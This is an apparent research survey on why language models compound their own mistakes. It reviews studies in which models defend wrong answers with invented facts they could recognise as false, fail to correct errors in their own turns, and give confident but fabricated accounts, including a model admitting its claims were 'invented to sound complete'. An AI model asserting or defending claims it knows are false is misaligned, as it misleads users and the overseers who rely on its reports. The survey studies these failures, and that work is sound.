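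A decline in performance between step 5 and step 100 is poor evidence for self-delusion unless the experimenter also compares histories of equal length with and without errors. If length alone causes the decline, performance should fall equally with both histories, whereas self-delusion predicts a larger fall with the one that contains errors.

### Histories the model never saw in training

Recordings of a good driver mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. If a car trained on them drifts towards the verge, it sees a view that the recordings barely contain, so its next action is less reliable and may take it further off course. This is called distribution shift, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that it can badly affect an imitator on long tasks.

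In a follow-up, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, its extra cost over T steps is at most

T²ε

where a completely wrong step costs 1. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of steps that one slip can spoil. With ε at one in 10,000, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps, but 100 for a task of 1,000 steps. Some problems really do produce quadratic growth, so a cleverer proof could not remove it in general.

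The extra cost can grow linearly with the number of steps if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound is then uTε, provided that ε now measures errors in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. With u = 5 and ε unchanged, the extra cost is at most 0.05 over 100 steps and 0.5 over 1,000. An agent that misspells a variable name adds little to the total cost, because the mistake will show up in the next error message, while one that deletes the only copy of a file adds a lot.

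Text-generation researchers call the same problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text that people wrote. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that it makes errors accumulate and worsens the generated text. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this accumulation. This makes sense if perplexity is measured on human text, because the model then never has to continue from its own errors.

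Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a model learning to imitate an expert doesn't necessarily need more demonstrations when tasks are longer. Their result assumes that the model is trained with the loss that language models use, that some setting of its parameters would reproduce the expert exactly, and that the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range. However, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that error can grow with task length when no setting of the parameters matches the expert. No language model can exactly reproduce everyone who has written on the web, so distribution shift remains a serious possible explanation for why errors follow errors in real agents.

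Distribution shift nevertheless disappears if the imitator is exact, because T²ε is zero when ε is zero. Self-delusion can persist even then, since the imitator in the two-box example predicts the expert's records perfectly and is still wrong about its own chances. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) make the same distinction in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*: in classical theory the imitator's error vanishes with infinite data, but hidden confounders break that guarantee.

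If a model predicts every next token exactly as people would write it, its documents have the same statistics as human documents, so they shouldn't drift or become incoherent any more than human writing does. Rohatgi and colleagues' version of this guarantee covers any quality that someone could judge from the prompt and the text, such as the correctness of a proof. It doesn't cover whether a file exists on a particular user's disk, because no one could judge that from the prompt and the text alone. An exact imitator could therefore write a coherent and convincing account of a file that isn't there.

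A test could separate distribution shift from self-delusion. Distribution shift should be worst when the history looks strange to the model, whether or not it is true. An accurate history in an unusual format could do harm, while a fluent false claim might do very little because it resembles the training text. Self-delusion predicts that the fluent claim will do more harm, because it reads as if its writer knew it was true.

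### Does a flawed history suggest a careless writer?

A model may also infer from its history what kind of author wrote the text. If the text so far contains mistakes, the author is probably careless, and careless authors make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning may be a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

Even a perfect imitator can assign a much higher probability to further errors after a single error. Suppose half the authors in the training text are careful and get 1% of their steps wrong, and the other half are careless and get 20% wrong. After ten correct steps, a perfect imitator assigns an 89% probability to a careful author and a 3% probability to an error in the next step. Software that samples the next step from these probabilities will sometimes pick a wrong one. The imitator then assigns a 70% probability to a careless author and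 a 14% probability to an error in the following step. This inference would be sound for text written by a person, but here the error came from random sampling rather than a careless author.

Douglas and colleagues use a card game to study a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and any other sequence loses. So a diamond is the best opening if the player then sticks to diamonds.

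Now suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them blunder in the second or third round. Those who open with a heart win half the time. Hearts therefore outnumber diamonds two to one among winners' openings, and a model asked to play as a winner opens with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because every winner who opened with a diamond also played diamonds in the next two rounds. The model wins two games in three overall, but it would win them all if it always opened with a diamond. It usually avoids that opening because other players blundered after it, even though the model itself would not.

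This game shows excessive caution more than errors following errors, because the model never blunders after a good opening. Such caution could still matter for agents. A model might avoid a plan that needs twenty correct steps in a row because most people who tried such plans failed, even if the model could carry out the steps reliably.

Predictor-policy incoherence is formally almost the same as self-delusion, with the author's competence as the hidden variable. If θ in the bandit formulas stood for the author's skill instead of the best arm, the model would still treat its own action as evidence about θ. Douglas and colleagues describe both failures as confounding, but say the model is confounded about a past state of the environment in self-delusion and about the agent's future actions in predictor-policy incoherence.

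That difference matters in practice because trying to open a file may disprove a false belief about it, whereas a belief that the writer is careless can become true. The model's next words depend on that belief, and any new mistakes then look like further confirmation. It is therefore clearer to use the term "self-delusion" only for beliefs about the world.

Authors may also be unaware of the hidden cause. Shao and colleagues give the example of airline staff who set profit margins without knowing about the fluctuating operating costs that also affect ticket prices. An imitator that reads past prices can learn to continue the fluctuations as if they were part of the staff's policy. Similarly, a tired writer might make several typos close together, and a model would learn from the text that typos come in runs.

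The best way to separate the two explanations is to tell the model plainly that its claim was wrong. The correction should weaken self-delusion, because it is evidence about the fact in question, but it should not restore the model's estimate of the author's competence, because it confirms that the author made a mistake. If a model accepts the correction and then makes more mistakes on unrelated matters, inference about the author is the better explanation.

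### Copying what is already there

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. A model given three English words with their French translations will usually translate a fourth. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model's own wrong answers may also serve as examples of how to answer wrongly. Larger models are better at learning from context, so if this explanation is right, using a larger model may not help. Copying might also explain why the *Pokémon* agent tends to repeat actions from a long history.

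Copying should depend on repetition. One wrong answer among fifty right ones is a weak pattern to copy, but a single confident claim can be enough for self-delusion. The errors should also spread differently. An agent that merely copies will keep mentioning the missing configuration file, while one that believes the file exists will make plans that depend on it and won't create it.

Arithmetic can also help test whether a model is copying its earlier errors. If its earlier sums are wrong by random amounts, there is no common error to copy. A higher error rate on the next sum would then need a different explanation, unless "give a wrong answer" counts as a pattern. If it does, an experiment may not be able to distinguish copying that pattern from inferring that the author is careless.

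### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The last explanation is that authors leave their corrections out of finished text. Suppose an author notices nine of every ten mistakes and deletes them before publishing. The published text then contains only the mistakes the author missed, with no corrections after them. A model that imitates this text perfectly will never write a correction, even if it has the knowledge to spot the mistake.

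Fine-tuning could strengthen the habit of leaving earlier errors uncorrected, because developers usually want demonstrations of good answers, which seldom include a mistake followed by an apology. The habit can't be universal, though, since Arbuzov and colleagues note that current models routinely revise an earlier interpretation mid-answer, and reasoning models often backtrack.

A model that lacks the habit of correcting itself can look self-deluded, since in both cases it carries on as though its claim were true. Asking about the claim in a fresh conversation won't distinguish the two, because a self-deluded model might also recognise the falsehood once the statement that misled it is gone. Keeping the history and watching what the model does is more informative. For example, if the model has falsely claimed that a file exists, it might quietly work around the missing file if it knows the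 truth but has no habit of saying so, whereas a model that believes its own claim would try to open the file.

### Predictions for each explanation

Several of these causes may operate in one model at once, so the predictions below are for each cause on its own. A model's prediction depends only on the tokens it reads, so it doesn't matter whether the model wrote a sentence or an experimenter planted it, as long as the text and its role label are identical. An experiment can instead vary the label, for instance by moving the same false claim from the model's turn to the user's. Clear feedback here means an observation that reveals the truth, such as a directory listing without the file.

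| Explanation | Does it need hidden information? | Does it survive perfect imitation? | Does it depend on who appears to have written the error? | Does clear feedback shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | Yes, a fact the author knew | Yes | Little, if both writers seem equally well informed | Yes |
| Independent errors | No | Only at the authors' own error rate | No, the history has no effect | No |
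| Loss of accuracy with length | No | No | No | No, feedback adds more text |
| Distribution shift | No | No | Only if the error is less familiar under one label | Only if it leads back to familiar situations |
| Inference about the author | Yes, but about the author's competence | Yes | Yes, a user's mistake says less about the model's own role | No, it confirms the mistake |
| Copying | No | As far as people repeat themselves | Less than on how often the error appears | Not reliably, as the error stays in the text |
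| Missing corrections | No | Yes, if the training text lacks them | Yes, people often correct each other in writing | Only if the model has learned to act on it |

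## Do models defend claims they could recognise as false?

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that two chat models often answered a question wrongly and then made up a fact to support the answer, although they could usually recognise the fact as false when asked about it separately. The paper calls this snowballing. Most of the questions contained everything needed to answer them, so the result is hard for the self-delusion argument to explain, because that argument depends on something being hidden from the model.

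### Primes, flights and senators

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Each question in the second set listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and the task was to determine whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. The third set was about whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the answer was always no. Defending a wrong answer therefore required a specific false claim, such as one about a factor, a flight or a senator.

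The first token was "yes" or "no" in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's, so both models nearly always answered before doing any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned this format from people, who also tend to say yes or no before they explain. But a person can think before speaking, whereas a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation before its first token. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, this is too little to solve large problems about primes or flight routes, so the first word is partly a guess.

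In one question, GPT-4 had to say whether a traveller could get from city F to city I using a list of flights. It said yes and gave a five-leg route: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, and B to I. Four of these flights were on the list, but the flight from K to G, which joined two otherwise separate groups of cities, was not. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same list in a new session and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. GPT-4 replied that there was no such flight.

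They checked the other wrong answers in the same way, by asking the model about its supporting claim in a new session:

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false support recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false support recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

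ChatGPT failed to recognise most of its false factors, which is not visible in the averages. The correct answer to every question about a factor was "no", so a model inclined to say no would have passed without doing any arithmetic. GPT-4 may have had this inclination, because it also answered "no" to three-quarters of the original questions about primes. The flight questions are stronger evidence because the models wrongly said yes when asked about the route, then correctly said no when asked about the flight they had invented.

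Both models have long been superseded. The conference version by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) includes a rerun from March 2024 with updated versions of the two models. They got 89% and 76% of the questions wrong and recognised 91% and 93% of their false claims. The conference version also adds Meta's Llama 2 70B, which recognised 94% of its own.

### Reasoning before answering

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's fell from 83% to 4%. Neither model got any of the senator questions wrong.

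Reasoning before answering prevented most of GPT-4's initial mistakes, but GPT-4 still usually defended the ones it made. It made 58 errors across the flight and prime questions, and it supported 55 of them with claims it could recognise as false.

The instruction did not change Llama 2's average error rate, which stayed at 67%. The conference version also tested questions that combined three problems, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even with the instruction, GPT-3.5 got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

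Changing how the software picked tokens made little difference. GPT-4's error rate stayed above 81% at a higher temperature, which gives less likely tokens a better chance of being picked. With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts (ten in this case) and chooses the most probable, Llama 2 made fewer errors about primes and more about senators, and its average error rate stayed the same. This isn't surprising, because a fluent defence of a wrong answer can be very probable text.

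### The computation behind a "no"

In the prime and flight examples, the text leaves out the work an author did before answering, rather than any fact about the world. People who write "No, 9,791 is not a prime number" have normally found a factor first, so a reader can infer from the "no" that a factor exists. A self-deluded model will draw the same inference from its own guess.

GPT-4's answer about 9,791 shows how this could work step by step. It said that the number was not prime and could be factored into 13 × 751, which is actually 9,763. Once GPT-4 had answered "no", it had to give a factor to explain the answer. A non-prime number of this size must have a prime factor no larger than 97, and 13 is a plausible candidate. People who write "13 ×" have usually done the division, so the result had to come next, and 751 is close to the true quotient of about 753.2. In a new session, GPT-4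 said that neither 13 nor 751 divided 9,791.

On this reading, reasoning first should help because the author's work is no longer hidden. When the attempted divisions are written out, the answer follows from text that the model can read. But the improvement is only weak evidence for self-delusion, because any theory in which the model starts its answer before it can finish the necessary computation predicts the same improvement.

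A more specific prediction is that reasoning should help less when the model doesn't know a fact than when it hasn't done a calculation. The evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two evaluations in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, including on fact-seeking questions. But *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that turning reasoning on reduced false claims in conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, although more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because the models differ in more than whether they reason.

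Some chat systems delete a model's written reasoning after each reply, so in the next turn the model reads its earlier answer without the reasoning behind it. If the user objects, the model might infer that it had good reasons it can no longer see. This inference is partly justified, because the model did some reasoning, but that reasoning may have been bad.

### Reasoning that comes too late

Writing the reasoning first helps only if it determines the answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. With its reasoning mode on, it was still wrong in 85–100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions. In one run, the reasoning mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash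 but did not settle whether it was. This result comes from one question put to one small model, and the question requires no difficult computation, so it is better evidence of a bad first guess surviving reasoning than of snowballing.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of an early answer in five small models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict the model's final yes or no before it had written any reasoning. The probes worked very well on most tasks and worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy the most.

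The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote, a technique known as steering. The models often switched answers, and sometimes invented support for the new one. Asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Without steering, it had stated a true premise and answered correctly. In other cases, the steered models wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

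The model can't have produced these false premises only by rereading its own wrong answer, because it had not yet written that answer. Apparently, a model can produce false support for an answer that exists only in its activations. However, Cox and colleagues applied the steering to every token, so it may have changed more than the intended answer. The steering also had little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested.

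Larger reasoning models seem to settle early on some questions and late on others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could decode the final answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the reasoning appeared to help produce the answer. The models backtracked almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large change of belief, so the backtracking was not just a stylistic habit.

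*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) likewise found that three reasoning models became committed to a solution gradually. Their commitment jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points around the point where they first tried out an assignment, such as by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". A supposition is not a claim, so a model can become committed to a choice without asserting anything.

The order of text on the page can also differ from the order in which the model wrote it. Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, and *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that they can settle on an answer before filling in the reasoning above it.

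### False claims in long answers

Snowballing should be weaker when later text doesn't have to support the earlier mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence of each, and let the model continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The share of correct facts in the next sentence fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

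Accuracy still fell as the biographies got longer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because the model had used up the facts it knew best. A wrong birth date is a mild test of snowballing because an actor's films don't depend on it, whereas the claim that 9,791 is not prime immediately needs a factor to support it. But the result does count against a strong version of the careless-author explanation, in which any visible mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

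*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from Qwen3 models and found a stronger link between neighbouring false claims in a model with 8 billion parameters than in the smallest model. In the smallest model, about 80% of claims were false after a false claim and about 74% after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. In the larger model, which made fewer mistakes overall, the figures were about 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71.

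This is roughly what self-delusion would produce if a larger model made fewer bad guesses but relied on them at least as much as a smaller model does. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so one gap in the model's knowledge can produce two false claims in a row. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison within answers that contained both true and false claims, which helps account for differences between topics but not for difficult passages within an answer.

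Chakrabarti also measured the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, which indicates its uncertainty. Uncertainty rose at the first false claim and fell by half within one token, while the model's disagreement with a larger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. A model can therefore look confident again almost immediately after a false claim.

In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used the reference model to adjust the smaller models' token probabilities after a false claim, and later false claims fell by 35–74%. The adjustment kept the average gap between the models fixed, but it used the reference model's knowledge to choose later tokens, so the experiment does not isolate the harm done by the original false claim.

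In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues also found more false claims in later turns of a conversation. They attribute this to early errors carrying forward, but later questions may also be more specific and therefore harder.

### Belief or consistency?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that snowballing happens because training teaches a model to continue text consistently. People who open with "no" usually go on to argue for "no", and a model could learn this pattern without believing its answer, as a debater learns to argue for an assigned side.

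Defending a false claim is hard to distinguish from believing it if belief just means assigning high probability to certain continuations, because a factorisation makes sense as a continuation only if the number isn't prime. A narrower test is whether the claim affects text unrelated to defending it. Suppose an agent has written that 9,791 is not prime and later needs a prime number for a program. It should avoid 9,791 if it believes its claim, but it might use the number anyway if it has only learned to defend its answers.

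*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to word associations. In its account, a false premise or repeated wrong answers strengthen the association with a false continuation, much as "Lion King" brings up "Elton John". This explanation doesn't require belief or a habit of consistency. It fits errors about names and facts better than the invented flight from K to G, because the researchers assigned the cities' letters at random.

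Zhang and colleagues' new-session test can't show whether a model could recognise a claim as false while defending it, because a model misled by its own wrong answer would also pass once that answer was removed. A better test keeps the history and asks the model about the claim.

OpenAI has done something close to this with a version of GPT-5 that it fine-tuned to confess misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, across five hallucination evaluations, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a claim as false after writing it, with the claim still in its history. It doesn't show that the model could have recognised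 this while writing the claim, because the confession came afterwards and the model had been trained to confess.

Claude Fable 5's admission in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* is weaker evidence of the same kind. When challenged, the model wrote that its false claims were "statements I invented to sound complete" rather than errors of memory. That explanation may be another plausible continuation, written to fit the researcher's objection.

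Agents that check mathematical proofs provide contrary evidence. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reports that a session that had written a flawed proof tended to accept it when checking. Using the same model in a separate session avoided this influence, but the model still missed subtle flaws, so some of the failures came from its general habits rather than its history. These observations were informal, and the paper gives no error rates for the two arrangements.

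Another approach is to test whether a model acts on what it has said. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 debate moral and safety questions with another model. Its stated position changed in 55% of cases and its actions, such as its choice of tools, in 41%. Those questions don't have a factual answer that the model could recognise as false, but the method could also work for questions about primes and flights.

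Researchers could in principle use probes to compare a model's internal state with what it writes, but it is unclear whether probes measure belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that a truth probe may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that ordinary probes tended to classify false claims as true when researchers had planted them through prompts or training. Probes designed to look for a difference could still separate most of the planted claims from true ones. If a probe classified a snowballed claim as true, it would therefore remain unclear whether the model believed it.

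Researchers could test for self-delusion more clearly by choosing the model's opening "yes" or "no" at random and telling the model that they had done so. The opening word would then give no evidence about the number, so a model that had been treating it as evidence should stop defending it, while a model that had only learned to be consistent might continue. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the later studies tried this, though moving a claim from the model's turn to the user's tests a related idea.

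## Do models treat their own words as they treat other people's?

One way to test the self-delusion argument is to show a model the same false claim once in its own turn and once in a user's. An agent that treated its actions as interventions would learn nothing about hidden facts from a claim it had made up, but it could learn something from the user's claim, since the user may have looked the matter up. It should therefore give up its own false claim at least as readily as the user's.

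To do this, the agent has to keep track of which words are its own. Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain. When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then avoid mistaking the body's own movement for an event in the outside world. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. The nearest equivalent of this copy in a language model is the role label on the model's turn.

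Training could instead teach a model to trust text under its own label more than text under the user's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) notes that standard post-training (the stages after pretraining) computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens and uses the user's words only as context. The model may also learn a less serious lesson from such data, that assistants correct users but seldom themselves. A good test therefore has to distinguish the claims a model relies on from those it objects to.

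### The same error under two labels

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply, and compared how 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering responded. In the simplest example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and "The answer is 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model objected and gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

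The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 solutions with real mistakes by language models. Tsui measured the difference between the two positions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

and found an average of 64.5%. For every 100 times a model recovered from an error in the user's message, it recovered only about 36 times from the same error in its own reply. The average was similar (62.8%) on tests of logic and object tracking. Two commercial models did somewhat better, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

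An agent that treated its own words as interventions would not behave like this. However, the comparison changes more than the apparent author. A model has to respond to a user's message, but it can end a reply that already contains an answer. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation, and limits the conclusions to "conversational role".

A model wouldn't necessarily be wrong to trust its own sums more than a user's, either. If it rarely gets simple arithmetic wrong and users often do, a sum in its own turn is better evidence. But this doesn't justify that trust in the 1 + 1 case, where the model could work out the answer without relying on an earlier one.

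### Why "Wait" helps

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the ability to correct these errors but weren't using it.

Adding "Wait" may work through the same inference that causes self-delusion. People who write "Wait" have usually just noticed a problem, so a model that treats its own text as evidence should conclude that there is one. Because every solution in the benchmark contained an error, a fair check would also add "Wait" to correct solutions, where a model that merely follows the word would sometimes abandon a right answer.

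Tsui's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contain almost no corrections. Tsui counted correction words ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in several datasets. In five widely used ones, the median example had none, and the 95th percentile was one. In two large datasets that reasoning models had generated, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, although over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model, which learned from about 600,000 traces, improved on all three sets of problems as well:

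| Model | Blind spot, trivial questions | Blind spot, inserted maths mistakes | Blind spot, real model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| After 5,306 correction traces | 9% | 35% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49% | 13% | Under 1% |

This is good evidence for the missing-corrections explanation. The traces were mostly about other subjects, so they are unlikely to have taught the model much arithmetic, and they didn't remove the role labels. They contained examples of writers correcting what they had just written. The result doesn't rule out self-delusion, because the same examples also show that a claim under the model's own label may be wrong. DeepSeek's model also kept a large blind spot on the trivial questions, where one might expect the correction habit to be easiest to apply.

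### Does the model represent who is speaking?

Tsui also looked for the role label inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded each model's activations at the last token of an error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences. Subtracting this average difference while a model processed an error in its own turn made it correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. The average difference was computed from one set of maths problems and also worked on the others, so it seems to represent the role rather than any particular content.

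At high strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own sentence were a message to answer. This fits the idea that models correct other people because a message from someone else needs a response. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it apparently works through a different mechanism.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found a similar direction by contrasting how a model represents the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue. Strengthening this direction made the model behave more like a user. However, the two roles are not fully separate. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, the assistant's preference for harmless tasks also appeared when the model was predicting the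 user's words.

A model therefore has some of the information it needs to treat its own words as interventions, but in Tsui's tests it used that information to check them less.

### The errors models really make

The 64.5% figure is for errors that someone else put in the model's turn. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors.

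The two figures measure different things, so the second doesn't correct the first. The blind spot compares success rates under two labels, and the 4.3–10.8% is the share of a model's own uncorrected errors that it caught after the label changed. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the errors the model had the knowledge to catch. Still, it suggests that changing the label alone would fix few of the mistakes models make in practice. A model that gets a problem wrong because it lacks the knowledge to solve it will usually miss the same error when a user makes it.

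GPT-4 did much better in Zhang and colleagues' snowballing tests, where it recognised most of its false supporting claims. The questions in those tests were unusual because they were hard to answer immediately but easy to check one claim at a time. Together, the results suggest that the effect of labelling a claim as the model's own depends heavily on how easily the model can check it.

### Naming an error and avoiding it

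In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into an agent's written reasoning and kept only the tasks where the agent failed to correct it over the next two turns. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a calculator result or a block of text marked as memory. They counted a correction only if the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

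They tested 12 combinations of models and tasks, with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the new labels produced a significant improvement, with the best label raising the correction rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points (9 combinations remained significant after allowing for the number of comparisons). Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Named the error when asked to audit | With the most effective label |
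|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 83% (memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, maths | 77% | 93% (user or memory, not significant) |

The label made less difference for most of the reasoning models. The improvement for gpt-oss-20B was not significant, and DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the error in all 57 of its trials, whatever the label. Qwen3-30B improved with the memory label, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will point out its own errors.

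Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim helped simply by drawing attention to it. When they repeated the claim inside the agent's own reasoning on Qwen2.5-72B, the correction rate rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory label. Telling the agent that its earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced how often it named the mistake from 17% to 3%.

Other checks suggest the role label was less decisive. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets alone, with no new role, raised the rate to 33%. The rate reached only 30% with a system message that had a nonsense tag in place of "memory", so much of the effect came from the word "memory". With an audit instruction to point out any wrong value "by name", the memory label added only 7 points. The agents may have been responding partly to clearer hints about what the researchers wanted them to mention.

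The most important result for the self-delusion argument is that the agents often avoided the error without mentioning it. When asked to audit their reasoning in the maths tasks, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 17% of cases but gave the right final answer in 77%, and Llama-3.3-70B never named it but was right in 70%. An agent that still believed that 5 × 16 = 96 would normally have carried the 96 into its answer, but these agents recalculated.

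Changing the label had no significant effect on final answers. With the memory label, Llama pointed out the error in 87% of cases but answered correctly in only 57%, down from 70%, a drop that could be due to chance. With the calculator label, it almost never pointed out the error but answered correctly in 87% of cases. Counting only explicit corrections would therefore be a misleading way to judge which condition helped the agent solve the problem.

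Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "addressability", the ability to single out a claim in their own reasoning and reject it. This seems to fit the silent cases, but it fits less well with another of their tests, on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. A false claim planted in the model's own reasoning ended up in its final answer 83% of the time. The same claim in a user's message, a calculator result or a memory block reached the answer at most 3.3% of the time, about as often as when no claim was planted.

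That 83% is much better evidence of reliance than a missing correction. But the problems and prompts differed from those in the main experiment, and it isn't clear why the model usually recovered in one experiment and usually failed in the other. Each step in a calculation also normally uses the result of the previous one, so the model may have continued from a wrong number without treating it as a statement from a knowledgeable source.

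When Chen and colleagues added just one sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the share of false outside claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%.

### When there is nothing to check

The models in these experiments seem to doubt users more readily than they doubt themselves. However, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* that most instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned to follow instructions) favour what the user has said over what the assistant has said. They tested 52 models on conversations in which the user and the assistant give conflicting information. For example, the user says that a letter stands for 12, the assistant says it stands for 47, and the model then has to give the letter's value. The user speaks first in half of the conversations and the assistant in the other half.

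In the 2025 version of the work, Pan and colleagues scored each model from −1, for always choosing the assistant's value, to +1, for always choosing the user's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8, which means they chose the user's value about nine times in ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no preference. Reasoning models were close to neutral, as were base models, which have had only pretraining.

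Whether the model can check the claim largely resolves the conflict with the correction experiments. The model can't calculate whether a letter stands for 12 or 47, and people normally decide what the letters in their own problems mean, so it is sensible to defer to the user. When a user writes that 5 × 16 = 96, the model can work out the product itself. Both results fit a model that has learned to respond to what users say by correcting what it can check and accepting the rest.

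Pan and colleagues use a similar argument to reconcile two older lines of research, one finding that models are too agreeable and the other that they stubbornly resist correction. In studies of agreeableness, nearly all the relevant information is in the user's messages. In studies of stubbornness, the conversation consists mostly of the model's long solutions, while the user contributes a short question and some feedback. A model that followed whichever side supplied more information would look agreeable in the first kind of study and stubborn in the second.

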